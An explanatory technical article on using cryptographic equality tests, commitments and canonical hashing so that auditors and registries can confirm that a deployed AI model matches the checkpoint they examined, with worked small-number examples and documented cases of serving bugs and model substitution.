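# Secure equality tests for showing that a deployed AI model matches an audited checkpoint

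## Why an audited model and a deployed model can differ

A secure equality test is a cryptographic protocol that lets two parties learn whether their secret values match while learning nothing else about them. One possible use is checking that a deployed AI model is the one an auditor examined before release. The developer sells a model under the same name, but outsiders have no easy way to confirm that it is the same model. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall et al., 2025) lists this check among the field's unsolved problems. *Certified Safe* (2024), which proposes that developers of advanced AI obtain approval before deployment, calls it "a significant challenge" even for a regulator with full access to the model it receives.

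An AI model is mostly a very long list of numbers, called weights, that the developer sets through training. The model's architecture determines the arithmetic done with them. A checkpoint is a saved copy of the weights at a given point, and developers save many of them, both during training and during later adjustments that make the model more helpful or more cautious. Serving software loads a checkpoint onto chips, splits the user's text into tokens (words or pieces of words), computes a probability for every token that could come next, picks one, and repeats. A temperature setting controls how random the pick is, and a top-p cutoff excludes unlikely tokens.

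The deployed model is the weights, code and settings that together produce the answers users receive. It is one part of a larger product. *Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (2026), from the British defence think tank RUSI, uses "system" only for a model combined with its interface, data pipelines and safety filters, and notes that one model can underpin many systems with different risk profiles.

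### The parties and their secrets

The developer trains the model and holds its weights. The auditor is an outside body such as METR, a non-profit that measures what AI models can do, or the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). Auditors rarely receive the weights. For its June 2026 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) used an API, an interface for sending prompts to the developer's servers, to access the final checkpoint and a "railfree" version without the usual safeguards. More than one version of GPT-5.6 Sol therefore existed at the time of the audit, and OpenAI supplied the label for each.

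A registry records which model an auditor examined. *AI Model Registries* (2024) proposes requiring makers of phones, search engines and other software to confirm, through as light a check as possible, that the AI models they build on are in an official registry. The registry must be able to recognise a model reliably, but it doesn't need a copy of it. The last party is the cloud host, if that is a separate company. Anthropic, for example, sells its Claude models directly and through Amazon's and Google's clouds, and runs them on three families of chip, according to its *A postmortem of three recent issues*.

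*Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) explains why developers may not want to give the auditor and the registry a copy of the weights. A leading model costs tens of millions of dollars or more to train, and anyone who obtains the weights gets most of what that money bought. Thieves may also misuse the model or pass it to others who will, and governments increasingly treat this as a matter of national security. Developers keep the architecture and training methods secret for similar commercial reasons, and even a precise description of a model's version can reveal some of this information.

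Auditors also have secrets to protect, mainly their test questions. If a developer sees the questions, they can end up in the next model's training data, and that model's score then means little. Questions about cyberattacks or biological weapons may themselves be dangerous. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes a Google pilot that protects both sides. Outside evaluators tested a Gemini Flash Lite model inside a sealed computing environment, where they could not see the weights and Google could not see their prompts. Before this pilot, a similar arrangement had been tried only with stand-ins for real secrets. In 2024, Anthropic and AISI used the old public model GPT-2 and a public dataset, according to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*.

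The simplest way to check a deployed model would be to repeat the audit on the public service, but that would send the auditor's private questions to the developer's servers. An auditor who could establish that the deployed model is the same as the audited one would not need to ask them again.

A developer may also have some reason to "swap out" the audited model for another because, as Bucknall and colleagues point out, the version that sells best may not be the one that does best in an audit. They suggest that every version could carry an arbitrary identifier that conveys nothing about the model. This would help honest parties keep their records straight, but a dishonest developer could still attach the old identifier to a new file.

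### Three meanings of "the same model"

Suppose a developer says that the deployed model is the same as the registered checkpoint, the one that the auditor examined and whose identity was recorded. The developer could mean that the two have the same stored bits, perform the same computation or behave the same way. One of these claims can be true while another is false, even for a toy model with a single weight, w = 0.5. The model multiplies its input x by w and answers "yes" if the result exceeds a threshold of 1. The threshold is stored in the serving settings, outside the weight file.

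Two files have *the same stored bits* if they agree in every bit. If a weight of 0.5 is saved as a 16-bit number in one file and a 32-bit number in the other, the files differ. But both formats represent 0.5 exactly, so software that widens every weight to 32 bits before multiplying will do *the same computation* from either file.

If the weight changes to 0.49, the computation is different, since an input of 3 gives 1.47 instead of 1.5. For whole-number inputs, the answer is still "no" up to 2 and "yes" from 3 upward. A test that used only whole numbers would therefore find *the same behaviour* despite the different computation, but the models disagree on some other inputs. At x = 2.02, the original gives 1.01 and answers "yes", while the altered model gives 0.9898 and answers "no".

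Two models can have the same stored bits and still differ in computation and behaviour, because the weight file is only part of what runs. For example, if the file with w = 0.5 is unchanged but the threshold is raised to 2, an input of 3 now gets a "no".

A real language model's output depends on many things outside the model file. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025), which presents a method for checking a provider's outputs, defines a full specification as the architecture and weights, the numerical precision, the temperature and cutoffs, and the seed for the random draws. Even when all of these are fixed, rounding differences can make two honest runs diverge. Hosts also alter the weights on purpose, for instance by quantization, which stores them with fewer bits to save memory. Quantization changes both the bits and the computation, but is meant to leave the model's behaviour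 nearly the same.

Users and regulators ultimately care about behaviour, and an outsider can observe it without anyone's permission, but it is the hardest of the three to establish. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) notes that modern language models with similar architectures or training objectives can behave so alike that tests on outputs alone are easy to defeat. The opposite error is also possible. An honest provider may choose its own temperature, cutoffs, hidden instructions and serving software without documenting them, and *API-TAIL* (2026) warns that an audit against one reference set-up will mistake those choices for a change of model.

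### Hashes and commitments

The standard way to check stored bits, by contrast, is to compare hashes, which takes very little computation. A hash is a short fingerprint of a file. SHA-256, a common hash function, reduces a file of any length to 256 bits. Changing a single bit of the file changes the hash unpredictably, and nobody knows a practical way to construct two files with the same hash. If a registry records the hash of the audited checkpoint, anyone who later holds a file can hash it and compare. Unlike an arbitrary identifier, the hash is computed from the file itself, so a match shows that the file is the audited checkpoint.

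A plain hash does leak something, because it allows guesses to be checked. With the toy model, an outsider could hash 0.49, 0.50 and 0.51 in turn and see which result matched the published value. Nobody could guess billions of weights that way. But a person who already held a candidate file, such as a stolen copy or a public model that the developer had quietly relabelled, could confirm the match at once. (Whether that is a defect depends on whose side one is on.)

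A commitment closes this gap. The developer picks a long random string r, joins it to the weights w, and publishes

C = H(r, w),

where H is the hash function. The weights and r stay secret. To open the commitment later, the developer reveals both to a checker, who recomputes the hash and compares it with C. A good commitment has two properties:

- Hiding: a person who sees only C learns nothing useful about w. Guessing no longer works, since each guess at w would have to come with the right r.
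- Binding: the developer cannot find a different w′ and r′ that produce the same C, and so cannot swap the weights after publishing.

Binding in this sense applies only to the committed value. A developer could correctly commit to the audited checkpoint and still serve users from another file.

### Documented differences

The best-documented case of a service deviating from its own reference was accidental. Between August and early September 2025, three overlapping bugs degraded the answers of several Claude models. Anthropic attributes the degradation to infrastructure bugs alone and says it never lowers quality because of demand or server load.

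The first bug sent some requests for Sonnet 4 to servers configured for much longer inputs. Starting on August 5, it affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. A routine change in how traffic was spread across servers later raised that share, which peaked at 16% during one hour on August 31. About 30% of users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server. The second bug occasionally gave high probability to tokens that should almost never appear, so an answer to an English question could contain Thai characters. The third was in a compiler, the program that translates code into chip instructions. A shortcut for finding the most probable tokens sometimes returned completely wrong results, but only for certain batch sizes and model configurations, and the same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next.

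A comparison of weight files would have missed at least the second and third of these, since the faults lay in how the servers turned the weights into text. The routing error was also hard to detect because a deployed model runs on many machines. Misrouting peaked in August at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's cloud and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's, so checking one host would have revealed little about the others. Sampling the affected service would not have been much more reliable at first. If each request had an independent 0.8% chance of being misrouted, an auditor sending 100 requests would have had about a 55% chance of reaching a misconfigured server at least once, and would still have had to notice the fault. Anthropic's own evaluations did not capture the degradation that users were reporting.

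Faults can also arise in the products built around a model. In April 2026, Anthropic traced another run of complaints to three changes in Claude Code and two related products. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* states that the API and the layer that runs the model were unaffected.

Kimi K2, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was hosted by separate companies. Its weights are public, so any vendor can download them and sell access. Karvonen and colleagues report that some vendors reached only 61 to 72% similarity to the reference implementation on tool calls, which are the model's requests to run an outside program such as a search. They describe the measure as coarse, and the figure is hard to interpret without a baseline, which Moonshot AI's *K2 Vendor Verifier* provides. The company sends 4,000 requests to each vendor and to its own service, and records whether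 each reply contains a tool call. Precision P is the share of the vendor's tool calls that the official service also made, recall R is the share of the official service's calls that the vendor also made, and the score is 2PR/(P + R).

In the November 2025 results, Moonshot's own service, run repeatedly against itself, averaged only 76% for one version of the model and 84% for another because the sampling is random, so Moonshot set the pass marks at 73% and 80%. The vendors NovitaAI (72.22%) and Chutes (68.10%) fell short on the first version, as did Groq (69.52%) and Nebius (50.60%) on the second. If the 61 to 72% figures are on the same scale, only the upper end is close to what a rerun of the same model produces.

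Moonshot AI's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* (2026) reported widespread differences between official and third-party services, and attributed a significant portion of user-reported anomalies to wrong sampling settings. Most of these differences can occur even when the vendor has the right weights. Moonshot advises vendors to update their serving software, add a mechanism that forces tool calls into the correct format, and rename the labels on earlier tool calls before the model reads them. Moonshot's own service had been doing that renaming automatically, outside the model, so a vendor with a perfect copy of the weights still lacked part of what the official service provided.

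Some resellers deliberately substitute one model for another. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) examines "shadow APIs", unofficial services that claim to resell well-known models. To calibrate its detection methods, the study recreated substitution patterns it had observed in the market, including a small model, GLM-4-9B, answering under the name GPT-5. A reseller trying to avoid detection would substitute models only some of the time. *API-TAIL* treats a low rate of substitution as the hard case because it saves the provider money while leaving most replies genuine.

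In other cases, outsiders evaluated a different version from the one released. The clearest case, from April 2025, involved a leaderboard rather than a safety audit. Meta entered its Llama 4 Maverick model on LMArena, a site that ranks models by having people vote between pairs of answers. LMArena later called the entry "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025) and said Meta should have made this clearer. LMArena also added the publicly downloadable version to the ranking and changed its own rules. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) describes the custom version's answers as longer, more heavily formatted and full of emoticons.

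In safety testing, the audited and deployed models usually differ because auditors get access shortly before launch, while the developer is still changing the model. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, which miclchen compiled with an AI model and spot-checked by hand, quotes OpenAI's statement that METR evaluated "an earlier checkpoint" of GPT-4.5, and Anthropic's statement that AISI received an early snapshot of Claude Sonnet 4.5 a week before its release. AISI also tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview before deployment and later received a newer checkpoint, which in 3 of 10 attempts completed a simulated cyberattack that no model had completed before. An audit of the earlier checkpoint would have understated the risk, even though nobody had cheated. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* concludes that later iterations of the same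 model can meaningfully change AISI's estimates.

A developer can also release a variant that has the same weights and differs only in how it runs. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) describes GPT-5.5 Pro as the same underlying model with a setting that uses more computation in parallel. OpenAI treats the safety results for GPT-5.5 as strong proxies for Pro, but tests Pro separately where it judges that the setting could materially change the risk.

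Some developers report testing the models they release. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which grades AI companies on safety, records in its entry on Anthropic that the final rounds of safety evaluations used the same model version that was released. This comes from Anthropic's own system card, and outsiders have had no independent way to confirm it.

Specialists think this gap can be closed. On May 17, 2026, the research organisations FAR.AI and the Center for AI Safety held a workshop on the Assurance and Verification of AI Development (AViD) for more than 100 researchers and engineers. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), the organisers' summary, singles out proving which version of a model is running as tractable with current methods and commercially useful. With such proof, an auditor or user could learn whether earlier evaluation results still apply, and a developer could detect tampering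 by its own staff. Anthropic has publicly committed to building a prototype that signs a model's outputs so that others can attribute them to a specific set of weights. According to the summary, however, many of the approaches discussed are not yet ready for large deployments, and current confidential-computing hardware is typically unsuitable for the largest models, whose weights take up several terabytes of memory.

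## How two parties test whether their secrets are equal

Suppose a registry has recorded a fingerprint of the registered checkpoint, and a cloud host has computed one from the weights it serves. Anyone who learns a fingerprint can use it to check candidate files, so the registry and the host need to compare their fingerprints without disclosing either.

The problem is older than AI audits. The Weizmann Institute's *The Envelope Please* describes two managers who have each received a sensitive complaint from an employee who asked to stay anonymous. They would like to know whether the same person complained to both, but neither can say a name first. Fagin, Naor and Winkler (1996), in *Comparing Information Without Leaking It*, judge solutions by six criteria:

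- Resolution: both parties find out whether their values match.
- Leakage: parties who follow the rules learn nothing else about each other's values.
- Privacy: outsiders learn nothing about the values.
- Security: a cheater can neither discover the other party's value without matching it nor learn the answer while denying it to the other party.
- Simplicity: the method is cheap to carry out and easy to understand.
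- Remoteness: the parties don't have to meet.

"Comparing Information Without Leaking It" rates the cryptographic solutions as quite satisfactory on everything except simplicity. Complexity is less of a problem for two organisations with engineers than for the two managers in the paper's example, but members of the public, who would have to trust the result of an audit, would have much the same difficulty as the managers.

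### From "who is richer?" to "are we equally rich?"

The cryptographic work began with a puzzle about two millionaires who want to know which of them is richer without revealing their fortunes. Yao, in *Protocols for Secure Computations* (1982), solved it and showed that two parties can compute any yes-or-no function of their private values in this way. The communication grows with the size of the circuit, the network of elementary logical operations that computes the function. Yao also identified a limit that no protocol can remove. A party can always behave as if it held a different value, so the most a protocol can do is make this the only way to cheat. (This is input substitution, and it is a serious matter when the party supplying the value is the one under inspection.)

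In *Proving Without Knowing* (1996), Jakobsson and Yung named the equality version the socialist millionaires' problem. They needed it to check a type of digital signature that can be verified only with help from the signer or an appointed confirmer. In their version, only one party learns the answer. In *A fair and efficient solution to the socialist millionaires’ problem* (2001), Traore, Boudot and Schoenmakers gave a protocol that convinces both parties of the answer. Their example is two gamblers who want to know whether they backed the same combination.

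*Improved User Authentication in Off-The-Record Messaging* (Alexander and Goldberg, 2007) adapts that protocol for an instant-messaging plugin. To make sure that no impostor sits between them, two friends each type in an answer that only they would know, and the software checks whether the answers match. The adaptation leaves out the original's optional fairness steps and uses as few messages as possible.

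### The socialist millionaires' protocol

Alice holds a secret x and Bob a secret y. (In an audit, Alice might be the host and Bob the registry.) They calculate modulo a large prime, keeping only the remainder after dividing by it. They also agree on a public number, g1, whose successive powers take q different values before repeating, where q is also prime. These q values form a group, so multiplying or dividing any two of them gives a value in the group. With numbers hundreds of digits long, raising g1 to a known power is quick, but recovering the power from the result, called finding a discrete logarithm, is impractical on ordinary computers. The messaging plugin used a 1,536-bit prime and g1 = 2.

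Alice and Bob begin by making two further numbers, g2 and g3, that neither of them controls. Alice picks random exponents a2 and a3 and sends g1^a2 and g1^a3. Bob picks b2 and b3 and sends g1^b2 and g1^b3. Each then raises the numbers received to his or her own exponents, so both arrive at

g2 = g1^(a2·b2) and g3 = g1^(a3·b3).

Next they blind their secrets. Alice picks another random exponent, a, and computes

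Pa = g3^a and Qa = g1^a · g2^x.

Bob does the same with a random b and his secret y to get Pb and Qb, and they exchange the pairs. Qa contains Alice's secret, but the factor g1^a hides it. Pa is computed from the same a and will later be used to cancel that factor.

Finally, Alice computes Ra = (Qa/Qb)^a3 and Bob computes Rb = (Qa/Qb)^b3. They swap these numbers, and each raises the one received to his or her own exponent. Both now have

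R = (Qa/Qb)^(a3·b3),

and they conclude that x = y if R = Pa/Pb.

To see why, write out the ratio of the Qs. Dividing Qa by Qb subtracts the exponents, which gives g1^(a−b) · g2^(x−y). Raising this to the power a3·b3 turns g1 into g3, by the definition of g3:

R = g3^(a−b) · g2^(a3·b3·(x−y)).

The first factor is exactly Pa/Pb. So

R = (Pa/Pb) · h^(x−y), where h = g2^(a3·b3).

If x = y, the last factor is h^0 = 1 and the check succeeds. If x and y differ, the check fails, because in a group of prime order q, raising any element except 1 to a power gives 1 only when that power is a multiple of q. The secrets must be smaller than q, or two values that differ by q would pass as equal. A 256-bit fingerprint is easily small enough.

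If the secrets x and y differ, the parties end up with h^(x−y). Neither party knows h, which is a random element other than 1, so to them h^(x−y) is also a random element other than 1, whatever the difference. They therefore can't tell from the result whether the secrets were close or unrelated.

That is also why Alice and Bob have to make g2 and g3 together. If Alice had chosen g2 alone, she would know the power k for which g2 = g1^k, and could compute h as g3^k. She could then test possible differences between x and y for as long as it took to find one that fitted. If she had chosen g3 alone, she could use Pb to work out g1^b, divide Qb by it, and test guesses at y against the result.

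### A run with small numbers

In a small example, the prime is 23 and g1 = 2. The powers of 2 modulo 23 are 2, 4, 8, 16, 9, 18, 13, 3, 6, 12 and 1, so the group has order 11. Alice picks a2 = 3 and a3 = 2 and sends 2^3 = 8 and 2^2 = 4. Bob picks b2 = 5 and b3 = 4 and sends 2^5 = 9 and 2^4 = 16. Both compute g2 = 2^15 = 16 and g3 = 2^8 = 3.

Alice's secret is x = 7 and her blinding exponent is a = 6, so Pa = 3^6 = 16 and Qa = 2^6 · 16^7 = 2. Bob's blinding exponent is b = 9, so Pb = 3^9 = 18. To divide by 18, they multiply by 9, because 18 · 9 = 162 leaves a remainder of 1. Hence Pa/Pb = 16 · 9 = 144, which leaves 6. The rest depends on Bob's secret:

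| | y = 7 | y = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Qb | 16 | 8 |
| Qa/Qb | 3 | 6 |
| Ra (Alice sends) | 9 | 13 |
| Rb (Bob sends) | 12 | 8 |
| R | 6 | 18 |
| Pa/Pb | 6 | 6 |
| Result | match | no match |

With numbers this small, Alice can work out Bob's secret. In the run with y = 4, she can look up Bob's 16 in the list of powers and see that b3 = 4. She then computes h = 16^8 = 12. The leftover factor is 18/6 = 3, and 12^3 also leaves a remainder of 3, so x − y = 3 and Bob's secret is 4. With a 1,536-bit prime, the same attack fails at the first step, finding b3.

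### Proofs that each party follows the rules

All of this assumes that Alice and Bob follow the protocol. A dishonest Alice could wait for Bob's Pb and Qb and send them back as her own Pa and Qa. Both ratios would then equal 1, and the test would pass even though she knew nothing about y. To prevent such cheating, the parties attach a zero-knowledge proof to every value, which shows that the sender followed the protocol but doesn't reveal the exponents.

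The simplest of these is due to the cryptographer Claus-Peter Schnorr. Alice uses it to show that she knows the a2 behind g1^a2:

1. She picks a random r and computes W = g1^r.
2. She hashes W to get a challenge, c.
3. She computes D = r − a2·c modulo q, and sends c and D along with g1^a2.
4. Bob computes g1^D · (g1^a2)^c and checks that its hash is c.

The check succeeds for an honest Alice because the two a2·c terms cancel, leaving g1^r, which is W. In the small group, suppose r = 10, so W = 12, and the hash gives c = 4. Then D = 10 − 3 · 4 = −2, which is 9 modulo 11. Bob computes 2^9 · 8^4 = 6 · 2 = 12, which equals W.

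The hash fixes the challenge c once Alice has chosen W, so she can't pick a convenient one. If she could answer two different challenges for the same W, c with D and c′ with D′, she could calculate a2 = (D − D′)/(c′ − c). Anyone who can answer whatever challenge comes up must therefore know a2. Bob doesn't learn a2 from D, because the random r hides it.

The same idea covers the later messages. When Alice sends Pa and Qa, she proves that she used the same a in both and that she knows the x inside Qa. To do this, she picks two random numbers, r1 and r2, hashes g3^r1 together with g1^r1 · g2^r2 to get c, and answers with r1 − a·c and r2 − x·c. (The appendix by Alexander and Goldberg misprints this step, with Bob's y, Pb and Qb in Alice's proof.) When she sends Ra, she proves that its exponent is the a3 she used for g3. Alice and Bob add different prefixes to everything they hash, so neither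 can replay the other's proof. The copying trick then fails because Alice would have to prove that she knows the exponents inside Bob's numbers.

Alice could still cheat by choosing a2 = 0, since she can honestly prove that she knows it. Then g2 = 1, Qa and Qb no longer depend on the secrets, and the test reports a match whether or not the secrets are equal. Choosing a3 = 0 has the same effect. Each party must reject a received value of 1 in the first exchange, and should also check that Pa differs from Pb and Qa from Qb. A host that wanted to fake a match would look for a missing check, so an auditor should confirm that the software performs them all.

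### What the secrecy depends on

The protocol's secrecy relies on the Decision Diffie–Hellman assumption that nobody who sees g1^u and g1^v can tell g1^(u·v) from a random element of the group. According to Alexander and Goldberg, if this assumption holds, an attacker can learn nothing about x and y except whether they are equal.

A large enough quantum computer would break the assumption, because Shor's algorithm finds discrete logarithms quickly. An eavesdropper could record a run today and later use such a machine to extract a from Pa, remove the blinding from Qa and recover x. If x were a hash of the checkpoint, the eavesdropper would get only the hash and not the weights. It would be worse if the host had a quantum computer during the run, because it could extract Bob's y from Pb and Qb and enter it as its own x.

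Cryptographers have candidate replacements. *Secure computation* means joint calculation on private inputs, and much of it can be built from a tool called oblivious transfer, described below. *Post-Quantum Cryptography from Quantum Stabilizer Decoding* (2026) constructs oblivious transfer and general secure computation that withstand cheating parties, assuming that a particular decoding problem is hard even for quantum computers. An equality test is a very small case of general secure computation, so this result covers it in principle, but an auditor choosing a protocol today would still need to find out how much computation and communication a working version requires.

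### One guess per run

Even a perfect equality test allows guessing, because a party can enter a guess and see whether it matches. The protocol prevents offline guessing, in which an attacker tests millions of candidates against one recorded exchange. Each guess requires a new run with the other party, who can count the failures and refuse to continue.

If a secret is equally likely to be any of N values, an attacker who gets n runs succeeds with probability n/N. If the secret's most likely value has probability 2^−δ, a single attempt succeeds with probability at most 2^−δ. *Natural Barriers to Quantum Extraction* (2026) uses this second bound, plus a negligible term, as the standard for password-based key exchange, a related task in which two parties get the same encryption key only if they typed the same password. The paper works towards meeting that standard against attackers with quantum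 computers.

When the secrets are fingerprints, a party with a short list of candidates can find the other's by repeating the test. If a registry knows that a host is serving one of 50 checkpoints and has all their fingerprints, it could enter them one at a time and identify the checkpoint after at most 49 runs, which is more than the host agreed to reveal. The two sides should therefore agree in advance on a maximum number of runs, and count runs that stop partway towards it.

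A cheater could also pass the test by relaying messages to someone who knows the secret. For example, a reseller without the registered checkpoint could open one run with the registry and another with the original developer, who has it, and pass messages between them until the registry saw a match. An impostor between two friends could attack the messaging plugin the same way, so the plugin hashes the friends' shared secret together with a session identifier and the fingerprints of both parties' keys. In a relayed run, the two friends hash different fingerprints and the test fails. A registry could similarly include both parties' names in the value being compared.

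### Who learns the answer first

Yao pointed out that in his millionaires' protocol, Bob works out who is richer and then tells Alice, so Bob could lie. The socialist millionaires' protocol lets both parties calculate the answer, but one of them still learns it first. In the compressed version, Alice sends g1^a2 and g1^a3, and Bob replies with g1^b2, g1^b3, Pb and Qb. Alice then sends Pa, Qa and Ra. Bob can now compute R and see the result, but Alice can't do the same unless he sends Rb.

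Cryptographers call a protocol fair if neither party can get the result while keeping it from the other. Complete fairness is impossible for two-party computation in general, so practical methods limit how far one party can get ahead. Traore and colleagues offer a fair version of their protocol in which the parties release the final values gradually. *How to fairly compare two objects?* (2015), a blog post, quotes their argument that Bob is never more than one bit ahead, so if he stops and searches for the remaining bits by brute force, Alice can do the same in at most twice the time.

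"Twice as long" assumes that both parties' computers are equally fast. An AI company can spread the search over far more machines than an auditor can, which would widen the gap. Gradual release also takes many more messages. *Fair Secure Two-Party Computation* (2003) presents another method of this type, in which the number of final rounds is proportional to a security parameter, for example 80. Alternatively, the parties can appoint a trusted server that they contact only if one of them quits.

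An audit probably does not need any of this. A host can hide a mismatch from the registry by quitting early, but it cannot produce a false match that way, so the registry can treat an unfinished run as a failure. The registry can also take Bob's role and see the result first. If it then stops responding, an honest host loses little, since it already expects a match, unless it wants something in writing to show its customers. A signed statement from the registry would serve that purpose better than a number the host has calculated itself.

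### Faster tests built from oblivious transfer

A single comparison with the socialist millionaires' protocol takes little computation and data. On a 3 GHz computer in 2007, each side needed about 1.2 seconds of calculation, or 2.4 seconds in total, plus the time to send four messages. The numbers exchanged, including proofs, total about 4 kilobytes. The model's size doesn't affect these figures if the input is a short hash of the model. Programs that make millions of comparisons, for instance to find which customers two companies have in common, need a faster method.

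Many of the faster protocols use oblivious transfer, in which a sender offers two messages and a receiver picks one. The sender doesn't learn which one was picked, and the receiver learns nothing about the other message. Geoffroy Couteau's equality test uses this to count the positions where two bit strings differ while keeping the count hidden.

Suppose again that x = 7 and y = 4, written in binary as 0111 and 0100. For each position, Alice picks a random mask between 0 and 4. She offers Bob two numbers, and he uses his bit to choose between them. She arranges them so that he receives her mask if their bits agree and her mask plus 1, modulo 5, if they differ. With masks 2, 4, 1 and 3, Bob receives 2, 4, 2 and 4. Alice's masks add to 10, which is 0 modulo 5, and Bob's numbers add to 12, which is 2. The totals would be equal modulo 5 only if every bit matched. Neither party sees both totals,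 so neither learns that exactly two bits differ.

The two parties have reduced testing whether x equals y to testing whether two smaller numbers are equal, and they can repeat this step. A 256-bit fingerprint shrinks to 9 bits, then to 4, then to 3, at which point a direct test is easy. They can do most of the work with random values before they know what they will be comparing.

*Efficient 2PC for Constant Round Secure Equality Testing and Comparison* (Lu, Kang and colleagues, 2025) presents a test that takes two rounds regardless of input length. The idea is easiest to follow for short inputs. In advance, Alice and Bob prepare a table that is all zeros except for a single 1 at position e + f, where only Alice knows e and only Bob knows f. They split each entry into two random-looking bits that combine to give the entry, and each of them holds one bit. During the test, Alice, who holds x,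 sends x + e, and Bob, who holds y, sends f − y. These sum to e + f + (x − y), which is the position of the 1 exactly when x = y. Alice and Bob then each look up their own bit of the entry at that position.

For 256-bit inputs, the table would need 2^256 entries. So the parties first convert the number of differing bits into two small numbers, one held by each party, that are equal only if no bits differ. This step, which is close to Couteau's reduction, cuts the table to about 512 entries.

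Lu and colleagues give formulas for the resources used by their own and earlier methods. The table below applies three of these formulas to a 256-bit fingerprint at a standard 128-bit security level, and adds the count for the socialist millionaires' protocol. In a garbled circuit, Yao's general method, one party encrypts a circuit gate by gate and the other evaluates it.

| Method | Bits sent in advance | Bits sent during the test | Designed to withstand a cheating party |
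|---|---|---|---|
| Socialist millionaires' protocol | 0 | about 33,000 | yes |
| Garbled circuit | 65,536 | 65,536 | no |
| Couteau | 98,304 | 538 | no |
| Lu and colleagues | 3,968 | 530 | no |

Even the largest of these amounts is trivial when comparing one checkpoint with another, so the last column should decide which method to use. The figures for the three faster methods assume "semi-honest" parties, who may study the messages they receive but always follow the protocol. Piske, van de Graaf and colleagues (2024) make the same assumption, although the secrecy of their equality test is otherwise unconditional. This assumption is a poor fit for a test meant to catch a host that may be serving the wrong model, though it is reasonable for two hospitals pooling records under a contract.

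Couteau's protocol and the one by Lu and colleagues give each party one bit, and the answer is "match" if the two bits differ. This suits larger calculations that use the answer as an intermediate step. But a host that knows it has the wrong model also knows the true answer is "no match", so it can change the answer to "match" by flipping its bit before handing it over. An audit using such a protocol would need an additional way to stop a party from altering its bit.

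### When only the auditor should learn the result

An auditor that is one of the two parties can use Jakobsson and Yung's one-sided test, in which the verifier learns whether the values match and the other party learns nothing about the verifier's value. They also describe an "extravagant" variant, in which the verifier is willing to reveal its own value once the other party has committed to one. In an audit, the developer may learn nothing new from this, since it normally has the registered checkpoint already.

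The auditor can also be a third party with no secret of its own. Suppose the registry holds x, the host holds y, and the auditor should find out only whether they are equal. The registry and the host agree privately on two random numbers, r and s, where r isn't zero. The registry sends the auditor r·x + s and the host sends r·y + s, both computed modulo a prime larger than any possible secret. The auditor checks whether the two messages are the same.

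Suppose the parties work modulo 11, with r = 5 and s = 3. A registry with x = 7 computes 5 × 7 + 3 = 38 and sends the remainder, 5. A host with y = 7 also sends 5, while a host with y = 4 computes 23 and sends 1. From 5 and 1 the auditor can tell that the secrets differ, but not by how much, because for every possible non-zero difference there is exactly one r that would have produced these messages. Adding s hides the secrets. *Concrete Functions in Private Simultaneous Quantum Messages* (2026) uses the same technique for any number of parties sending quantum messages. The parties all multiply their inputs by one shared random factor, so that every kind of mismatch looks the same to the receiver.

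The security of this version doesn't depend on any mathematical problem being hard to solve, so a quantum computer wouldn't help the auditor learn more. It also doesn't need Schnorr proofs, because any number the host sends is the correct message for some value of y. The host can therefore cheat only by entering a different value.

This method requires more trust between the registry and the host. Both know r and s, so either could pass them to the auditor, who could then recover both secrets. They also need new values of r and s for every test, since an auditor who saw the same message twice would know that the secret hadn't changed. The registry also has to encrypt its message so that only the auditor can read it. Otherwise, the host could intercept the message and send the auditor a copy, and the auditor would see a match even if the secrets differed.

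## What to compare, and what a match proves

The equality tests compare values a few hundred bits long, but the weights of a large model can fill terabytes. So the parties first have to reduce each checkpoint to one short value, using exactly the same method.

### From a checkpoint to one short value

A hash function reads bytes in order, but a model is a collection of separate arrays of numbers, called tensors, which software can write to a file in many ways. For example, a model might have only two weights, 0.5 and 0.25, stored as 16-bit numbers that are 3800 and 3400 in hexadecimal. A program that writes 0.5 first produces 38 00 34 00 if it puts the high byte of each number first, or 00 38 00 34 if it puts the low byte first. A program that writes 0.25 first, with the high byte of each number first, produces 34 00 38 00. All three files hold the same model, but their hashes are unrelated.

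The parties therefore need a canonical byte order, an agreed rule for writing out the weights. *Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle* (Sharif, 2026) proposes taking the SHA-256 hash of all the tensors joined together "in canonical order". The document, one company's submission to the body that sets internet standards, expired in October 2026 and does not define that order. A usable rule would have to fix the order of the tensors (alphabetical by name, say), the order of the numbers inside each tensor, and the number format. It should also put each tensor's name and shape before its numbers. Otherwise, a table with two rows and three columns could produce the same bytes as one with three rows and two columns, and two models that compute different things would pass as equal.

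File boundaries cause similar trouble. Large generative models usually come as many files, according to *Guidance for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* from C2PA, an industry group that sets standards for recording where digital content came from. The usual remedy is a manifest, which lists all the files with the hash of each. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a format in which the publisher signs such a manifest, which can cover weights, configuration files, datasets and the tokenizer. Anyone who downloads the model can then check that the files are unaltered. But a manifest of files is a poor choice for comparing a registry's copy with a host's copy, because two parties who split the same weights into files of different sizes get different manifests, a problem that a list of tensors avoids.

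The parties also have to decide what to leave out. A value computed from the weights alone will match even if the host has changed a setting that alters the answers, such as the threshold in the toy model. If the value also covers the serving code, it will fail to match when an engineer corrects a spelling mistake in a comment. It is sensible to compute separate values for the weights and for everything else, so that a mismatch in one doesn't hide a match in the other.

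### Hashing in parallel

SHA-256 processes a file in 64-byte blocks and can't begin a block until it has finished the previous one. A trillion weights of two bytes each take up 2 terabytes, so hashing them in a single stream at 2 gigabytes per second takes about 17 minutes. That is acceptable once per release but a nuisance if hundreds of servers have to do it at every restart.

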